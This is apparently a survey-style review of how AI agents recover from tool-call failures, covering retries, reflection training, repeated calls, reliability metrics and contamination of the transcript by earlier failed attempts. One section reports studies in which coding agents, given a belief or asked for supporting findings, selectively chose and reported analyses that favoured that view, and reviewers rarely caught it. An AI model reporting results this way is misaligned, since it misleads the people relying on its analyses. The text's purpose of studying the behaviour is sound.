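Unlike Gumaan's models, some of the models Woo and colleagues tested responded strongly to a clearer message. Adding one sentence that told the model to call the tool again with the corrected value raised Qwen3-8B's correction rate from 2% to 100%. After temporary errors, a similar sentence telling it to retry raised its retry rate only from 0% to 8%. When the researchers deleted the failed call and put the error and the advice in a note in the user's message, Qwen3-8B took the right action every time in both situations. Because the note told the model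 what to do, this result shows that it could follow advice, but not that it could diagnose the error itself.

Deleting the failed call made Llama models less likely to stop when no retry could succeed. With the standard transcript, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of permanent errors. It stopped after 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and after all of them when the harness kept the call and put the same note in a new user message. The choice made little difference to most other models.

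Deleting a failed action from the transcript can also help. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested Qwen3-8B on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Adding one failed action and its error message to the transcript lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, while adding neutral text of the same length lowered it by 0.9 to 2.3. Deleting one real failure raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points. The agent may have taken other actions since that failure, in which case deleting it would not have returned the agent to the point where it made the mistake.

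These results suggest that a harness should keep a record of what failed and why, at least until the agent gets past the problem. For very small models, it should also leave out the exact text of the call.

### When there is no error to react to

When an agent crops an image and the result is blurred, it gets no error message. Gumaan and Woo et al. computed corrective gain only for explicit failures in text, so it is unknown whether an unclear crop makes a model more or less likely to request the same crop again. Woo et al.'s system also doesn't intervene on ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, because the right next step varies from case to case.

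AGIBenchmark included operations, such as bookings, that returned an unclear status. The main problem was that agents didn't try again or check. In 235 of the 310 runs that Zhu and colleagues examined, the agent neither successfully looked up what had happened nor successfully retried the operation.

The completion rates are consistent with agents assuming the operation had worked. When the operation had taken effect, agents completed 67 of 180 runs, close to the 70 of 180 they completed when there was no ambiguity. When it had not taken effect, they completed 14 of 180. Zhu and colleagues made both breakdowns after seeing the data, but the difference is large.

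A blind retry here could make a second booking. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a harness that checks whether the action has already taken effect before allowing a retry. This led to far fewer duplicate actions than retrying immediately. An agent that crops a photograph can safely repeat the call, but it has no record to check, so it has to judge from the crop itself whether trying again is worthwhile.

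*ViRA* (2026), a system for very large images, prompts the agent to make that judgement. After every successful zoom, the harness adds a hint to zoom again if the detail is still small or unclear. This gives the agent a reason to retry without an error message, but the hint only suggests changing the level of detail, which can't help if the camera never recorded what the agent is looking for.

### Training agents to diagnose before they retry

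Another approach is to train the agent to write down what went wrong before its next call. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, call this structured reflection. They took correct sequences of tool calls and broke one call in each by corrupting its arguments, choosing the wrong tool, repeating a call or making calls in the wrong order. A language model wrote the error message that would follow, compared the broken call with the correct one and drafted a diagnosis, which people edited.

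The researchers used about 5,000 of these examples for reinforcement learning. The reward depended on how closely the model's diagnosis matched the edited one and on whether its new call had exactly the right tool and arguments, with penalties for missing or extra calls. It gave credit for the diagnosis as well as the correction, unlike a reward based only on the outcome.

The training helped more with parameters than with choosing tools. The table shows accuracy before and after training on two parts of a standard tool-calling test, one with a missing parameter and one with a missing function.

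| Model | Missing parameter | Missing function |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% → 5.0% | 6.5% → 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% → 13.5% | 11.0% → 13.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.5% → 17.0% | 19.0% → 19.5% |

Su, Wan and colleagues conclude that choosing the right tool remains harder than correcting the arguments of a plausible one. The evidence is indirect, because coping with a missing function isn't quite the same as abandoning a tool that has failed. Llama-3.1-8B also improved equally on both.

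On a separate test of about 1,000 broken calls, asking Llama-3.1-8B to reflect, with no extra training, raised its first-attempt success rate from 0.7% to 1.5%. Training it to imitate the examples raised the rate to 3.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 4.7%. With five attempts, the reinforcement-learning version succeeded at least once on 26.4% of the calls, compared with 6.8% for the original model. The models were small and the errors were artificial, and most calls remained broken even after training.

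Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve error correction too. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained model and its original version each took one step after the same 191 failed tool calls. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them and the original 27.2%.

Agents seem to get better at changing their approach when their training includes situations where the usual approach fails. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's success on their altered tasks only from 7.1% to 11.1%. Success reached 29.5% when half of the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, and 37.9% when the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for using these labels in particular ways added little or made results worse.

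*ReGRPO* (2026) applies structured reflection to agents that use images. In its example, a text-reading tool returns nothing for part of a picture, and the agent has to cite that result, explain it and propose a fix. The agent concludes that the crop was wrong and either widens it or switches to a tool that locates objects. But an empty result could also mean that the text is too blurred to read or that the crop contains none, so widening the crop may not address the cause. The agent could look for text in the crop itself before choosing a fix.

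## Do more rounds of tool calls make the answer more reliable?

Even a retry that changes the right thing can return a wrong result. More rounds of calls tend to produce more right answers but also more wrong ones. The proportion of right answers depends on when the agent stops and whether its later calls repeat earlier mistakes.

Take the number plate again, with a fourth character that is really a 3. Suppose each new crop has a 30% chance of looking clearly like a 3, a 10% chance of looking clearly like an 8 and a 60% chance of staying ambiguous. Suppose also that the outcome of one crop has no bearing on the next, and that the agent answers as soon as it gets a clear reading. The chance that *n* crops in a row are all ambiguous is 0.6ⁿ, and three out of four clear readings are right, so:

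- P(right answer within *n* calls) = 0.75 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ)
- P(wrong answer within *n* calls) = 0.25 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ)

| Calls allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No clear reading | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 48% | 16% | 36% | 75% |
| 3 | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| 5 | 69% | 23% | 8% | 75% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | 1% | 75% |

With five calls instead of one, right answers rise from 30% to 69% and wrong answers from 10% to 23%. The agent answers more often, but the share of its answers that are right stays at 75%, so a user has no more reason to trust an answer than after a single call.

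Whether extra calls are worth making depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, and we ignore the resources each call uses, each call has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.1*c*, which is positive only when *c* is below 3. Someone who will use the answer to send a parking fine to the car's owner may well set *c* higher than that. The agent should then report that the character is unclear, even if it has calls left.

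Extra calls do more harm when what the agent is looking for isn't there. Suppose the user asks whether the car displays a parking permit, and it doesn't. Each crop of the windscreen has a 10% chance of showing a reflection that looks like a permit, and the agent stops when it sees one. Over five independent crops, the chance of a false finding is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Over ten crops, it is 65%.

### Waiting for two readings to agree

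The agent could wait until two clear readings of the character agree. The first two clear readings are both right 56.25% of the time (0.75²). They disagree 37.5% of the time, and the agent then uses a third clear reading to decide, which is right 75% of the time. If the agent can make as many calls as it needs, it is therefore right about 84% of the time (0.5625 + 0.375 × 0.75).

With a limit of five calls, the agent gives the right answer 46% of the time, a wrong answer 7% of the time and no answer 47% of the time. When it does answer, it is right about 87% of the time. This is slightly higher than without the limit, because in some cases where the readings disagree, the agent runs out of calls before it can settle on a wrong answer. The same rule cuts the chance of a false permit over five crops from 41% to 8%.

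These gains require independent errors. Suppose mud closes the left side of the 3 on one plate in four, so that every clear reading of those plates is an 8 and every clear reading of the others is a 3. A single clear reading is still right 75% of the time. Two clear readings of the same plate always agree, even when they are wrong, so requiring agreement leaves accuracy at 75% and only makes the agent answer less often. Within five calls, it answers on 66% of plates, compared with 92% if it accepts the first clear reading. If errors are shared like this on half of all plates and independent on the other half, requiring agreement gives an accuracy of about 80% with unlimited calls.

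Most of the failed checks in ToxicBench shared an error with the first result because they used the same faulty tool.

Shared errors also change the permit example. If the false findings come from reflections in the photographs themselves, one photograph in ten may give a false finding in every crop, and the other nine may give none. Checking five crops then produces a false finding 10% of the time, the same as checking one. The extra crops don't add false findings, but they don't expose them either. The 41% figure applies when the errors in each call are independent, as they might be if the agent tries a series of different filters.

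*RETOOL-VIDEO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a case in which an agent avoided counting the same evidence twice. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, had to count the scenes of toilet cleaning in a video. It checked several short clips one at a time, and four of them showed someone cleaning a toilet. Instead of answering four, the agent sorted the clips by time and found two pairs, with only a quarter of a second between the clips in each pair. It merged each pair and answered two. Two crops of one blurred character repeat the same evidence in much the same way.

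### Trying again until the result looks right

The agent reading the number plate has so far accepted any clear reading. Suppose instead that it expects an 8, so it accepts a clear 8 but treats a clear 3 as a bad crop and tries again. The chance that it finds an 8 within five calls is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 23% when it accepts the first clear reading. If it expected a 3, it would find one 83% of the time. The answer now depends heavily on the first guess, even though every crop is a fair look at the plate.

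Researchers who analyse data can fall into the same habit. They choose which people to include, what to measure and which statistical model to fit, and different reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) examined whether coding agents fall into this habit too. The tool results were real and the data left room for more than one conclusion, so this is one of the few experiments that come close to testing ambiguous results.

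In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents running in Claude Code analysed data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state. Every agent received the same request to analyse the data rigorously, and its instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief taken from one side of the real debate. Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models in each, and could see all its earlier results. It then chose one of the hundred analyses to report. There were two beliefs per question and twenty agents for each belief, which made 160 reports.

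In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, and choosing which analysis to report widened the gap further. On immigration, the final gap was 72% as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare, two-fifths of the agents' gap remained, and agents on each side still reported effects that fitted their beliefs.

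The transcripts help explain the drift. Two agents fitted almost the same simple model and got small negative estimates. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and then fitted models that adjusted for differences between countries. Either response would be reasonable by itself, but bias enters when an agent's belief affects which results prompt it to make another call.

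A reviewer who sees only the final report can hardly detect this. GPT-5.4, acting as a reviewer, found no major errors in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they read. Miao and colleagues propose measuring how selective a report is with the m-value, the probability that another analysis path would have produced a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents carry out and log many reasonable analyses.

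Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same question about immigration and again left the results unaltered. They ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) twenty times each. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in 2 of 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When told to look for supporting findings, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20, although its estimates barely changed.

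The instruction changed how the agent turned its estimates into a verdict. One possible rule is that the hypothesis has support if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. Alizadeh and colleagues report that Claude Code left such rules out instead of loosening them. Under neutral instructions, it fitted an average of 53 models per run, and about a fifth of the estimates were significantly negative. A typical run therefore gave it around ten results to choose from that could support the hypothesis, even though more than three-quarters of all estimates showed no clear effect.

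The two studies differ on whether a belief alone changes agents' results. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents an anti-immigration view without asking for supporting results, the agents chose different methods, but their average estimates and verdicts didn't change. One possible reason for the difference is that Miao and colleagues required ten rounds and then a single choice out of a hundred, which gives a belief many chances to influence the outcome. The studies also used different models and instructions, so the cause is uncertain.

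### What happens when agents get more rounds

The best direct test on images varies the number of calls an agent may make while keeping the questions the same. *Mini-o3* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for the model of the same name. Accuracy on the hard part of VisualProbe kept rising as the limit increased from 4 turns to 32. The crops were real, and many of the early ones would have missed their target because the questions involve tiny objects surrounded by similar ones.

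Mini-o3's training limited each attempt to six turns, and at first more than a fifth of attempts hit that limit. Standard training gives such attempts no reward, which teaches a model to answer early even if it has found nothing. Lai and colleagues instead left these attempts out of the training update. This change raised the share of the model's correct answers that took eight or more turns from 1.1% to 14.2%.

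By the same figures, Mini-o3's longest searches added little to its score. Of its correct answers, 53.3% took fewer than four turns, 85.7% took fewer than eight, and only 2.0% took sixteen or more. Mini-o3 scored 48.0% on these questions, so searches of sixteen or more turns contributed about one percentage point.

A rising curve also doesn't show that the answers became more trustworthy. A search that hits the limit counts as wrong, so a higher limit raises the score by letting more searches finish. In the number-plate table, likewise, the number of right answers more than doubles while the share of given answers that were right stays at 75%. To show whether answers became more trustworthy or more searches finished, a study has to report wrong answers and unfinished searches separately.

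Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *MRC-MMAgent* that allowing a second round of review did not improve accuracy. They trained small Qwen models to search the web and zoom into images in two roles. As solver, the model gathers evidence and proposes an answer. As inspector, it reads the whole trajectory and either accepts the answer or sends the solver back for more evidence. Accuracy was 50.9% when the inspector could send the solver back at most once and 50.3% when it could do so at most twice, and the model wrote 60% more text with the higher limit. These figures come from the first 100 steps of training, and allowing the second return added only 0.4 tool calls per question on average, so the result is weak evidence about agents that use many more calls.

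How often the inspector sent answers back mattered somewhat more. Before training, it sent back 98.3% of answers, and the system scored 62.7%. After training, it sent back only 60.4%, and the score was slightly higher, at 64.0%. On V*, where the original photograph is usually enough, an inspector in the larger model accepted 99.8% of first answers.

Making several calls at once can even lower accuracy. One version of the video agent required each request to match an existing tool exactly. On a benchmark of long videos, it scored 70.5% when it made one request at a time and 63.2% when it could make several per round. A second version had a component that repaired faulty requests or broke them into steps the tools could carry out. It scored 68.4% with one request at a time and 74.6% when it could make several. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that without repairs, the extra calls filled the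 transcript with noisy results. The pattern was similar on one of the two other benchmarks. On the other, which used short videos, allowing several requests at once helped both versions slightly.

### Why harder tasks distort the curves

Many studies keep the call limit fixed, let the agent decide how many calls to make, and compare the attempts that used few calls with those that used many. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for AgentFounder, a web search agent with 30 billion parameters that could make up to 128 calls per task. On four benchmarks, accuracy was generally higher for attempts with fewer calls, and it averaged 17.5% for attempts with more than 40. The search results were real and unaltered.

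Agents make more calls on difficult questions, which they are already less likely to answer correctly, so lower accuracy after many calls does not show that the later calls reduced accuracy. AgentFounder made many calls on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, and scored 39.9% on the English questions. It made fewer calls on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and scored 72.8%.

A second version of the number-plate example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all photographs are good. Each crop of a good one has a 60% chance of showing a clear 3 and is otherwise ambiguous. The other half are poor, and each crop of those has a 20% chance of showing a false 8 and is otherwise ambiguous. For the first call, the averages are the same as before: 30% right, 10% wrong and 60% ambiguous. If the agent stops at the first clear reading, its answers are distributed like this:

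| Call that gave the answer | Right | Wrong | Right, among these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.0% | 10.0% | 75% |
| Second | 12.0% | 8.0% | 60% |
| Third | 4.8% | 6.4% | 43% |
| Fourth | 1.9% | 5.1% | 27% |
| Fifth | 0.8% | 4.1% | 16% |

Accuracy falls from 75% on the first call to 16% on the fifth, although the fifth crop of any photograph is as good as the first. The agent finishes with the good photographs early, so nearly all the photographs that reach a fifth call are poor. Five calls now give 49% right answers and 34% wrong ones, much worse than the 69% and 23% the simpler model predicted from the same first call.

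A curve like this is a reason to trust a clear reading less when it follows four ambiguous ones than when it comes on the first call, because a run of ambiguous results is a sign of a poor photograph. The curve isn't enough for designers to decide whether to lower the agent's limit on tool calls.

The video agent's results have the same weakness. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that its accuracy stayed steady between one and four calls and did not keep rising with longer chains. Accuracy tracked the share of calls that succeeded more closely than the number of calls. This is consistent with usable results mattering more than the number of results, but calls may also tend to succeed on easier questions.

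In one of AgentFounder's long trajectories, the question asked, through a series of riddles, which buyer at the Paris Air Show had placed as many firm orders for aircraft as options. By step 49 the agent had decided that it had enough evidence to answer Riyadh Air, which had ordered 25 aircraft with options on 25 more. It then made one more search, about ASL Aviation, and found that ASL had also placed as many firm orders as options at the 2019 show, so two buyers now fitted the main clue. The agent chose Riyadh Air because its order was more recent, and this was correct. But it had misread another clue, about a nuisance that affected the whole city, as referring to electric scooters instead of bedbugs, and it didn't correct that mistake in fifty steps.

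### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that averages 60% accuracy may solve the same 60% of tasks on every run, or it may solve each task on some runs and fail it on others. Researchers use two measures to distinguish these cases. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *n* runs, the estimated pass^*k* for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. For example, with seven successes in ten runs, the estimate for three runs is 35/120, or 29%.

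*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks such as editing a document or changing a setting on a computer. An agent running GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%. It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks in some runs but not others, and about 22% in none.

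They then tried several ways to make the agents more consistent. They let an agent that had failed retry up to five times, telling it either only that it had failed or also how its work differed from what the task required. They also rewrote unclear instructions in advance. Starting from the rewritten instructions, they had a model study earlier runs, write a plan for the next ones, and refine that plan after another set of runs. Each cell below gives average success, followed by the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

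| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 62.3% / 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 73.0% / 63.2% | 77.4% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan | 71.0% / 61.8% | 71.3% / 63.2% | 56.7% / 43.5% |
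| Clearer instructions and a refined plan | 72.5% / 65.1% | 73.0% / 66.2% | 56.3% / 42.4% |

Retries helped all three models on both measures, and retries with an explanation of the failure helped much more. For GPT-5, clearer instructions with no retries worked better than up to five retries without an explanation. Some of the unreliability evidently came from ambiguity in the tasks, and retrying is a slow way to find the right interpretation.

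GPT-5 improved when given a plan based on earlier runs, and improved again with a refined version. Claude became less consistent with the first plan, and the refined plan only returned it to about its starting level. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this happened because Claude prefers to solve tasks with code. Code can change files or settings without changing the screen, so the model that studied the runs may have missed those changes and written a poor plan. The researchers did not test this explanation.

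These gains depended on information that an agent usually lacks. The retries began only when the benchmark's scoring program had found a failure, and the plans used that program's record of which runs had succeeded. Pass@*k* has the same limit. AgentFounder answered 31.5% of the English BrowseComp questions correctly with one run and 75.8% correctly in at least one of sixteen runs, but a user with sixteen different answers would still have to work out which one was right.

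Removing randomness did not make the computer-use agents reliable. When the researchers made three smaller models always choose the most likely next word, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two of them but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Small differences in the computer's state can still change how a run goes. Purely cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the same share for Claude from 61.2% to 55.7%.

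Runs can agree and still be wrong, so agreement between runs differs from pass^*k*, which counts only correct runs. If an agent misreads the muddy plate as an 8 every time, its runs agree perfectly but its pass^*k* is zero. A user who doesn't know the right number can check only whether the runs agree.

### Why a second attempt isn't a fresh one

All ten runs of GPT-5 failed on 22% of tasks. If every run had had the same 57.6% chance of success on every task, at least one of the ten would have succeeded on nearly all tasks. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, partly because some tasks are harder for the agent than others. A failed attempt that stays in the transcript may also make the next one less likely to succeed.

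Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, built a mathematical model of the second cause. A first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀. After a failure, the transcript contains the failed work, and each later attempt succeeds with a lower probability, *p*₁. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is then:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)^(*K*−1)

Yang applied this to published results for Verdent, a coding agent that fixes bugs in real software. Verdent succeeded on 76.1% of tasks at the first attempt and on 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded on 98.6% within three. By this account, one failure cuts the chance of success on the next attempt from 76.1% to 11.3%, which is the value of *p*₁ needed to match the observed 81.2%. If a task takes eight steps, the error rate per step rises from 3.4% to 23.9% after a failure.

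The close match between model and data proves very little, because Yang chose *p*₁ to reproduce the one figure that the model explains. Differences in task difficulty explain that figure equally well. If Verdent could never solve 18.8% of the tasks and solved each of the others 93.7% of the time, entirely fresh attempts would also give success rates of 76.1% for one attempt and 81.2% for three.

Task difficulty can have a large effect, as Yang's comparison with two other coding agents shows. Both agents started each attempt afresh, with no failed work in the transcript. USEagent succeeded on 33.2% of tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, but would have reached 86.7% if its attempts were independent. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, but would have reached 79.0%. Both shortfalls are about twice the size of Verdent's, and Yang attributes them to task difficulty. Yang also calculates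 that clearing the transcript would let Verdent solve 21% more tasks with the same three attempts, but that figure assumes fresh attempts are independent, which these two agents' results contradict.

Experiments that change what the transcript contains give better evidence that failed attempts do harm. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested eleven models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The new attempts also tended to contain errors structured like the earlier ones. In the most severely affected models, repeated self-correction made the answers steadily worse. These were reasoning tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for agents whose calls bring in new evidence. *The Cost of Failure* tested agents that acted in a household simulation and saw the results, and found that leaving a failed action in the transcript also lowered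 success.

Together these results suggest that an agent's attempts share errors from two sources, its earlier conclusions and the input itself, and that starting over removes only the first. If the agent with the muddy plate restarts with an empty transcript, it no longer sees its earlier conclusion that the character is an 8, but mud still obscures the character in the photograph.
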